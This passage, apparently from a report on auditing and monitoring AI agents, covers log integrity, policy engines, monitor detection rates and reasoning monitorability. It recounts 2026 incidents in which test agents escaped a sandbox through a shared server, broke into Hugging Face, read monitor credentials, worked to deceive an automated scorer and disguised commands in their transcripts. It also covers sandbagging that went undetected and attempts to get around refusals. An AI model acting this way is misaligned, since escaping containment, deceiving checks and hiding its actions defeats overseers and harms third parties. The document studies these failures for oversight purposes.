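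The chain also does not show that every action reached the log. An unlogged action gets no sequence number, so it leaves no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another chained log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the extra email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

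Zhao proves that better protection of a log cannot reveal purchases that were never logged. If the purchasing agent makes two authorised purchases and logs both, the log is the same as if it had also made an unauthorised purchase and left it out. The hashes and signatures are the same too. A reviewer who reads only the log cannot tell the two cases apart, so if he concludes that every purchase was authorised, he will be wrong in the second case. The proof assumes that the agent can make a purchase without logging it. A payment program that rejects unlogged orders prevents this for the orders it handles.

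According to Zhao, the 2026 preprint *Hearsay* tested 28 omissions and fabrications that researchers had inserted into the log an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The errors were few and artificial, but the result is what we would expect from the proof.

Numbering actions earlier can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design for recording several agents at once, in which separate programs watch the points an agent must pass through to use a tool, send a message or delegate a task. The programs number the events on each channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. Actions on a channel that no program watches still leave neither an entry nor a gap.

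Protecting a log this way takes little time. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, chained record. The system added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

### From a record to a finding

A reviewer may be unable to reach a decision even with an accurate and complete log. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a record can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events only if it places them in the categories the rule uses and contains the relation the answer depends on. That relation might be who authorised an action, when their authority ended, or which document a piece of information came from.

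The 9:17 order was within the agent's authority only if someone had granted that authority, it covered this order, and nobody had withdrawn it by 9:17. If the log contains only the time, the order and a note that the payment program permitted it, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the agent had authority. The manager may have left the list of approved suppliers unchanged all morning, or he may have removed this supplier at 9:05 while the payment program went on using the old list until 9:30. The log would be identical in both cases, but the agent had authority only in the first.

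Recording the permission, its terms, and its start and end times would resolve that doubt. The reviewer would also need the week's other orders to apply the $500 limit. If the agent had already spent $350, the $180 order brought the total to $530.

The log's categories also need to be specific enough to show whether a permission covers an action. Suppose the manager authorised the agent to buy office supplies, and the log correctly links a $60 payment to that permission. If the entry reads only "payment, $60", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent bought envelopes, which the permission covers, or paid the first month's rent on a printer, which it doesn't.

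Janssen applies the same reasoning to the AI Act. A bare log may satisfy at least part of the duty to record events without showing that a person could have intervened. To show this, it would have to record who had the power to stop the system and how much time they had.

The logic is sound, but it comes close to restating that a record can't answer a question without the facts needed to answer it. Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if logs in use already contained these facts, and has designed an experiment to find out, but has not yet run it. One panel of experts would receive bare action logs, another would also receive the links between events, and a third would receive the logs with both links and legal categories. If the panel with bare logs did as well as the panel with everything, the criterion would be false or trivial.

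A reviewer can also ask the manager when he changed the supplier list. A log entry therefore doesn't have to contain everything the reviewer needs, as long as it identifies the permission and the firm keeps old versions of its permissions and lists.

Janssen also acknowledges that the claim does not cover judgements about a whole pattern of conduct, such as whether a hiring agent treats applicants fairly, and that a record with the right categories and links is legible but can still be incomplete or false.

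### Reasons owed to a credit applicant

A consumer-credit business had this problem with agents it was already using. American law requires a lender that rejects an applicant to state the specific main reasons, which must accurately describe the factors it considered. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents they helped deploy to check applicants' identities for a credit product. A coordinating agent assigned work to others that verified documents, retrieved credit-bureau data and looked up company policy. About four in five cases finished the same day, compared with a median of two to three days under the old process.

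Guda and colleagues found that the agents' tools produced logs that were good enough for fixing faults, but the entries lacked the applicant's case number. An auditor who started from a rejected application could not reliably trace which documents and policy checks had led to the rejection. They also found that, without additional software, no agent framework produced a record of each decision that could supply the reasons the law requires.

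The team solved this by including the case number in every tool call, which let internal auditors reconstruct the full sequence of calls for any case. But developers had to change and retest every existing tool. Including the case number when they first built the tools would have taken less work.

A case number did not solve every problem. The company dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agent kept applying the old policy while the new one waited for a person to sign it off. A log entry naming the old policy would have been accurate, but a reviewer would also have needed to know that the compliance team had replaced it. Internal auditors found the mistake; the system's own monitoring did not.

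Guda and colleagues also prove that, under their design, a reviewer can use the case number alone to establish whether the agents followed five control rules. The proof holds only if every tool call passes through the logging layer and the log contains every field the rules refer to, and even a fully documented case can end in a wrong decision.

This is a practitioners' account of their own project, and outsiders can't check it because the institution's audit records are confidential. It is still useful evidence because it describes failures the team had reason to play down, but it doesn't show how common those failures are elsewhere.

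### Joining the logs of several agents

The credit business could impose one case number because it controlled the whole process. Imposing one is harder when agents belong to different companies. Suppose the purchasing agent asks another company's agent to find the cheapest toner, and that agent places the order through its own account. The firm's log shows a request, the other company's log shows a search and an order, and the supplier's log shows a sale to a customer that the supplier may not connect with the firm. All three logs may be accurate, but nobody has a record of the whole transaction.

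Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a log shows which agent called an outside service but not which agent had asked it to. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes every hand-off between agents as a potential gap in accountability. It adds that systems rarely use cryptography to verify the trust relationships between agents. A log entry that names the delegating agent may therefore record only what another agent claimed.

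Kainan and Hershman propose a way to join the records when agents write software. A program's version history shows what changed, but not which agent sessions produced the change or which model and tools they used. A session's log often can't name the final change, because that change doesn't exist until later. Under their proposal:

1. Each session keeps its own log, with an identifier and, where possible, the identifier of the session that started it.
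2. When someone saves the change, the software creates a signed statement that identifies it.
3. The statement cites each session's log by location and hash, and names the person accountable for the work.
4. Before the company releases the change, a separate program checks the statement and blocks the release if it is missing or a log doesn't match.

A reviewer can then start from the change, such as an order placed by a purchasing agent, and work back to everything that contributed to it.

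The format makes some of the most useful links optional. A valid statement need not name a human reviewer, and a valid session log need not identify the session that started it. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't prove that a statement's claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. They have not reported using the design in practice. They also work for JFrog, which sells the kind of software registry the design depends on.

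Even when agents' logs are perfectly joined, they may not show what information passed between the agents. Janssen imagines one agent that may read confidential information about a business deal and another that may send messages to a trading desk. Each acts within its permissions. The organisation has a problem only if something the first agent read reached the traders through the second. In time order, the log entries show that the first agent read confidential information before the second sent a message, which is grounds for suspicion. To establish a breach, a reviewer needs a record of where the message's contents came from.

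If the links are already missing, investigators can sometimes recover some of them. Nian and colleagues describe a method that gives each agent's writing a faint statistical pattern, which someone with the right key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text. In a harder test, after the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the rate fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method could help show which agent wrote a misleading passage in a report, but not whether anybody had authorised a purchase.

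### What surveys show about deployed agents

The survey evidence is better on what companies disclose than on what their logs contain. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025, including how users can monitor them. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Developers had four weeks to correct the findings but commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents.

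A blank entry means that the researchers found no information about a feature, which may still exist. They also did not test the agents. The index is good evidence that customers often can't judge an agent's safety from what its developer publishes, but it can't show how many agents keep logs that a reviewer could use.

Nian and colleagues compared published methods rather than products. They judged that none met all the conditions for a usable audit and that only two protected their records against undetected changes. They also cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, almost two-thirds of which concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from the language model. The scan did not measure logging, but software that an attacker can manipulate is a poor source of evidence.

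Much of this work builds on *Visibility into AI Agents*, in which Chan and colleagues described in 2024 what identifiers, monitoring and logs could offer, without building a complete system. Engineers have since produced many designs for logs. Work on identifiers appears to have progressed less, since Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI systems. A supplier that receives an order from such an agent can record the sale but may be unable to record that an agent made the purchase.

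## Automated monitors that read agent logs

An agent can write log entries much faster than a person can read them. An automated monitor can check every entry instead of a sample, but somebody still has to decide what happens when it finds something.

### How software recognises a violation

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as rejecting any order above $500 or any supplier not on the approved list. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same facts, so an auditor can check a decision by running the rule again. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) requires this property because otherwise nobody could verify the monitor's records.

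They also argue that rules should account for what the agent has already done. Reading a customer database may be harmless, and so may emailing another company, but an agent that does one and then the other may be leaking data. A rule that checks each action separately can't be used to distinguish these cases. It would also miss the purchasing agent replacing a blocked $360 order with two $180 orders.

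Rules work only for problems that somebody foresaw. A trained classifier is more flexible because it learns from labelled examples to tell suspicious activity from ordinary activity. Some classifiers read text. Others look for patterns in a model's internal activity while it generates text, and OpenAI uses this kind in its monitoring.

A language model can read a whole transcript and judge whether the agent went beyond its instructions. It might flag a printer rental that nobody asked the purchasing agent to make, even if no rule mentions renting. But it costs more to run than a rule, and it may judge the same transcript differently on another run. Kaptein and colleagues would therefore log the language model's verdict as a step in the agent's work and leave the final decision to a fixed rule.

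Operators can combine these methods to save money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that check every token (a word or part of a word) a model generates. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

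### Monitoring after, during and before an action

A monitor that reads the log overnight can find a bad order but can't prevent it. According to Kaptein and colleagues, reading logs afterward may be all an operator can do if it rents an agent from a company that shares logs but doesn't let anyone intercept the agent's actions.

A faster monitor can alert a person while the agent is still working. At OpenAI, a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. These are targets, and OpenAI gives no figures for how long alerts and reviews have taken.

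Thirty minutes, though quick for a committee, is slow for an agent that places an order in seconds. OpenAI therefore lets software intervene while customers use GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem. The agent doesn't wait for the monitor, so harm can occur before the pause. If the purchasing agent worked this way, the first bad order might go through and the monitor might prevent the next one.

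Other monitors check each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user's permission for every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an alternative in which a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

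### When monitoring becomes prior approval

A monitor that only alerts someone is a form of reporting, however fast it is, because the agent's options stay the same until a person acts. A monitor is a form of prior approval if no action can run until the monitor clears it. On Epstein and O'Halloran's list of constraints, it would belong with approval by another agency, not with reporting requirements. OpenAI's pausing monitor is closer to a legislative veto, since the agent may act unless something stops it.

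The scheme that Kaptein and colleagues propose shows how approval and reporting can work together. Before each step, a "policy engine" takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed action and what other agents have been doing. Each rule *j* returns a score πⱼ between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the action would break that rule. The engine then calculates the probability that the action would break at least one rule:

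v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ).

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to email a supplier. It has read data that the firm rates 3 out of 5 for sensitivity, so the rule on leaks returns 3/5 = 0.6. It has taken 40 of its 200 allowed steps, so the rule on overlong tasks returns 0.2. The combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The engine can let the action pass, block it and end the task, or "steer" the agent, for instance by pausing until a person approves. If the firm sets the engine to steer any action that scores between 0.3 and 0.8, the engine holds the email until the manager approves it.

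This formula can make an engine too strict as rules accumulate. If twenty rules each return only 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, and the email still waits. The formula also treats the rules as independent, but related rules aren't. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules for a while without enforcing them, to see what they would have stopped. They acknowledge that the scores in existing systems measure seriousness and are not tested probabilities.

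At every step, the engine logs its score, its decision and the version of the rules in force. For the 9:17 order, a reviewer could see whether the payment program was still applying the old supplier list. The log also includes attempts the engine blocked.

Such an engine adds no new constraint when it applies a fixed rule. If the firm has already capped spending at $500, software that rejects a $600 order merely enforces the cap, although enforcing a limit can matter more than writing it down. This is less true of a language model that decides whether an order "looks wrong", because the model has discretion, like an official with the power to refuse permits. It should therefore report its decisions to the firm through a log.

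The engine gives prior approval only if the agent has to go through it. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance from voluntary compliance, in which the agent is supposed to consult the engine but could skip the step. They recommend that an engine block everything when it fails, at least where regulators require guarantees. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no results. Two of them work for Kyvvu, a company developing a product of this kind.

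### What it costs to read everything

Software weakens two objections to police patrols: that they take the principal's time and that they cover only a sample. A patrol that reads every log can also find harms that no victim has noticed, such as a slightly inflated price on every order.

OpenAI's experience suggests that firms can afford to have software read every log entry. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. At that rate, a firm that spends $1,000 a month running its purchasing agent would pay about $200 more for a similar monitor. A person who spent one minute on each of 10,000 log entries would need about 167 hours. Automated monitoring can also expand with the activity it oversees, unlike a committee's staff.

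Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). Since 7 August it has also required monitoring of all of Astra's other internal tool use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company extended monitoring to all customer work in which Astra uses tools, at "significant compute cost".

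Even with full coverage, the monitor has gaps. Some customers' software sends requests without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI says the system checks each of these requests but can't link them into a sequence or pause the conversation. It could therefore miss a violation that is visible only across several steps. OpenAI also can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation, because it has promised some customers not to retain their data.

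Software can also reduce the effort that fire-alarm oversight takes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find misconduct from users' responses to it. An angry reply can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for. But this method, like other fire alarms, depends on the user noticing that something went wrong.

### Five true alerts among ten thousand

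Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 10 are violations. Its monitor catches half of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions. It therefore produces 5 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. A person who opens an alert has about one chance in 2,000 of finding a violation.

In general, the share of alerts that are true is

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

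where p is the share of actions that are violations, r is the share of violations the monitor catches, and f is the share of legitimate actions it wrongly flags. Here p is 0.00001, so even a small f produces far more false alerts than true ones.

| Change to the monitor or the agents | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,001 |
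| The monitor catches every violation | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 5 | 1,000 | 1 in 201 |
| The agents commit 10,000 violations | 5,000 | 9,900 | About 1 in 3 |

Reducing false alarms helps the reader much more than catching additional violations does. The table also shows that the same monitor's alerts are much more useful for agents that misbehave often than for agents that rarely do.

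If each alert takes three minutes to check, 10,005 alerts take about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. Without the monitor, a person would need 50,000 hours to check all million actions at the same pace. The monitor therefore makes the patrol a hundred times faster, but it misses half of the violations, and few office managers could do the checking that remains. Automated reading makes patrols practical only if the operator also has the resources to judge the alerts.

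An operator can send the alerts through another, more careful monitor before anyone sees them. According to Anthropic figures relayed by the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage of Claude Code's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the full process wrongly flagged 0.4%. The extra stage also raised the share of missed violations from 6.6% to 17%. In the example with a million actions, it would remove about 81,000 false alerts and miss about one more of the ten violations. That seems a good trade if people must read the alerts, but about 4,000 false ones would remain.

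Ranking alerts by severity also reduces how much people have to read. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its programming agent, using software to simulate the tools' replies. Its monitor gave Astra's work 34 flags, about 0.06% of tasks, at the severity level for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It gave less serious flags to 13.62% of tasks, or about 7,400. Someone could read the 34 more serious cases in an afternoon. These counts don't show how many violations the monitor missed.

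### Who reads the alerts

OpenAI's staff respond to the most urgent alerts about its internal work. OpenAI says that customers using some of its products can read an explanation of a pause and decide whether it is safe to continue. Companies can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. A security team is probably better suited to review them, because the user wants the task finished, much as the health officials in Udaipur wanted to avoid trouble with the nurses.

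People also become careless when they make many similar decisions. In an Anthropic comparison described by the website Hyrax, testers who approved commands by hand stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

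Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since users who see fewer requests can leave its product running for longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. But the decline among human reviewers fits the warning from Kaptein and colleagues that people given too much material and too little time may rubber-stamp it.

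Hyrax also reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The difference suggests that people review more carefully when they have a few substantial decisions to make, though plans may also contain more to object to. A manager, for example, might do better to approve a monthly purchasing plan and leave individual orders to software.

A monitor that blocks actions automatically needs fewer people to read the logs, but its mistakes still disrupt the agent's work. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would block about 10,000 of every million legitimate actions, and the agent would have to find another way to finish the task or ask for help.

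### Measured detection rates

The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's classifier comes from 52 real cases in which an agent did more than the user intended. Anthropic's examples of such behaviour include an agent that deleted parts of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial cases of data theft, the classifier missed 5.7%.

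An outside test produced a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on common maintenance jobs, such as cancelling tasks or cleaning up old files. The researchers varied how specific the instructions were, how much damage the agent could do and how risky the job was. Claude Code let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded its authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions (19.8%).

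BestHub points out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the researchers deliberately put things the agent was allowed to change next to things it was not. Another language model did most of the labelling and people checked it, so some labels may be wrong. Operators can expect more misses when an agent's instructions are vague.

The system missed many violations because they never reached the third tier of its review. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached that tier, and the published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed violations did not, so better judgement there would not have caught them.

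| Monitor | Test | Violations missed | Legitimate actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real overeager actions; 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 1,000 artificial data thefts | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's classifier | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | Not given |
| Human testers | The same dangerous commands | 86.4% | Not given |
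| Claude Code's auto mode | 253 actions close to the limits of authority | 81% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI's monitor of reasoning and actions | Attacks on a planted decoy | 0% | Not given |
| First layer of OpenAI's production monitor | Deliberate underperformance on programming tasks | More than 50% | Not given |

The last two rows, from OpenAI, show that detection depends heavily on the type of violation. An attack on a decoy server leaves obvious traces in the agent's actions, while deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) looks like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of the sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

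Some summary scores don't show how many false alarms a monitor raises. OpenAI reports many of its results as a "g-mean²", which is the share of violations a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 50% of violations and clears 99% of innocent cases scores 0.495, as does one that catches 99% and clears 50%. In a million actions with 10 violations, the first would produce about 10,000 false alerts and the second about 500,000.

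### Written reasoning as evidence

Before it acts, a model such as Astra can work through the problem in a written "chain of thought". This text can reveal what a log of actions leaves out. If the purchasing agent splits an order in two, the log shows two ordinary purchases, but the agent's chain of thought might mention the $200 approval limit.

In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called agents' reasoning a valuable but "fragile" source of evidence, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's tests support the claim that it is valuable, because monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

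OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information, mostly because it was shorter and left out evidence a monitor needs. In most of the tests, the difference largely disappeared when Astra wrote at greater length. Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's, though OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to a quirk of the tests. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

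Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models arbitrary instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. This gives less reason to assume that the reasoning a monitor reads is complete, though it doesn't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary use.

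The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar changes. Astra followed such instructions in 93% of its samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI also tested how well the models solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra's "time horizon", a measure of the difficulty of problems a model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that can do more without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read. AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitors.

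OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside text about something else, so tasks that require long reasoning should remain visible. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when instructed to hide misconduct, but monitors with access to its actions caught far more of the misconduct than those with access only to its reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts were alarmed by a new design used in Astra, mainly because other companies might extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in design do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still investigating the cause.

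An AI agent's written reasoning, like an agency's report, is its own account of what it did. An operator can use it to decide where to look, but should not assume that something didn't happen because the reasoning does not mention it.

### How models behave when they know about a monitor

OpenAI's tests offer some evidence on whether an agent acts differently when it expects to be monitored, though they mostly measure what Astra wrote. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to avoid detection.

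In those cases, knowing about the monitor changed the record but didn't prevent the act. This resembles the nurses in Udaipur, whose recorded excuses increased while their attendance fell. But Astra was following an instruction to attack, so the test can't show whether monitoring would discourage it from misbehaving unprompted. The effect also doesn't appear in every test. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, the monitor caught about as much as before. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions caught every attack on the decoy.

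Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Because this could make Astra look better behaved than it is, OpenAI removed the cases in which either model mentioned an evaluation. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Removing those cases reduces the risk of bias but doesn't eliminate it, since a model could suspect a test without writing so.

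Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. On one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed this awareness and Apollo had little time for testing.

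An agent may also try to get around a monitor that has just stopped it. OpenAI tested what models do after an automated reviewer refuses a command. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was a system warning, such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An operator can't assume that blocking an action ends the attempt, and should record what the agent does next.

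In one test, AISI gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, so the rates might differ in real work. Still, the result is evidence that telling an agent what it may not do changes its conduct, and none of these tests provides evidence as strong that telling it someone is watching has that effect.

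Developers can also use what monitors find to change the next model. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, which could make later models less likely to do either, even when no one is monitoring them. Penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals is riskier, because the model may learn to leave the evidence out of its reasoning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning in this way. A developer may not need to promise not to look, as the manager in Prat's model does, but it has a good reason to read a model's reasoning without rewarding or penalising the model for it.

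## How unauthorised actions by AI agents came to light in 2026

Tests of automated monitors rely on violations that people planted or provoked. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real systems without authorisation. The companies and governments involved have since published enough dates to show how long each action went unnoticed. Such an action can come to light through an automated monitor, someone who reads the logs later, or an outside party such as the victim. All the cases below involve OpenAI's agents, and most of the dates come from OpenAI.

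### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. But it let them download approved software from a shared server, which they used to exchange messages and get online.

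Agents had been misusing the server for two months. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. At about that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this message board and noticed the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed.

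On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI's security monitor raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued, and late on 4 July their activity crashed the server. After another alert on 5 July, staff discovered that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by just after midnight on 8 July agents were online again.

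In June, the monitor raised an alert within about a day, and the people who read it correctly identified the source but let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. The repairs in July also left the agents with the same reason to look for a way out. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

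Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. To act on the signs it does notice, a firm needs to decide in advance who can stop an agent and how much evidence they need to do so. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of conduct staff must escalate and who may halt the work.

### Two companies with half the record each

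Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, copied private code and data, and collected credentials for other internal systems. Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it did so through connections among security signals, which its software sorts using a language model. The company reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model had carried it out.

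OpenAI learned of the attack from that disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI did not notice for a week that its own agents were involved. The dates OpenAI later published are consistent with that account.

The connection came to light because agents then attacked OpenAI's own cloud systems. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitor raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. The delay gave the agents a chance to use those credentials to interfere with the monitor, though OpenAI does not report that they did.

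While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another online service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its records also contained the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and disclosed this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

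Hugging Face had a record of what the attackers did but could not identify them. OpenAI knew whose agents had been running but had not checked what they did outside its systems. The stolen credentials linked the two companies' information, as the case number linked the credit business's logs. This match depended on luck, and would probably have taken longer if the agents had not left copies of the credentials where OpenAI could find them.

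OpenAI blocked the test from running and, on 25 July, stopped all work with the research model that had driven most of the attack. It also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and says the current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert on 27 June. Under a new rule, staff should pause the work unless they can quickly establish that an alert is a false alarm. This addresses that failure more directly than a better monitor would. OpenAI is also developing software that would end a test if nobody answers an alert.

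### Reading the logs afterwards

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Reading the messages alone, at one minute each, would have taken a person more than 1,100 hours, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

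Hugging Face also used AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. An operator that relies on software to read its logs should therefore check beforehand that the software will process the logs of a real attack.

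Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, as shown in a later timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Its detailed account depended on records the attacker had left behind, because the company reconstructed the actions from the agent's own logs on an outside computing service, according to the passage quoted by skybrian (2026) in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

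The transcripts also offer rare evidence of how agents behave when they expect someone to read their logs. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into a program. Within hours of starting the message board, agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

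Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues think its main purpose was to learn how the scorer operated, whereas Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the answers. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the prospect of review discouraged a simple form of cheating but led to a much more harmful one, because the agents still wanted to pass and had another way to try. Strict limits on driving hours similarly led truckers to speed.

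The agents were responding to a program that could fail them, so this does not show how they would have responded to a human overseer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

Some agents also tampered with the record. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained entries where an agent had disguised the command it was running, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately preserved what the agents submitted while a different command ran. A chain of hashes would not expose such an entry. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not compare the two findings.

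### Eighty-four days in Australia

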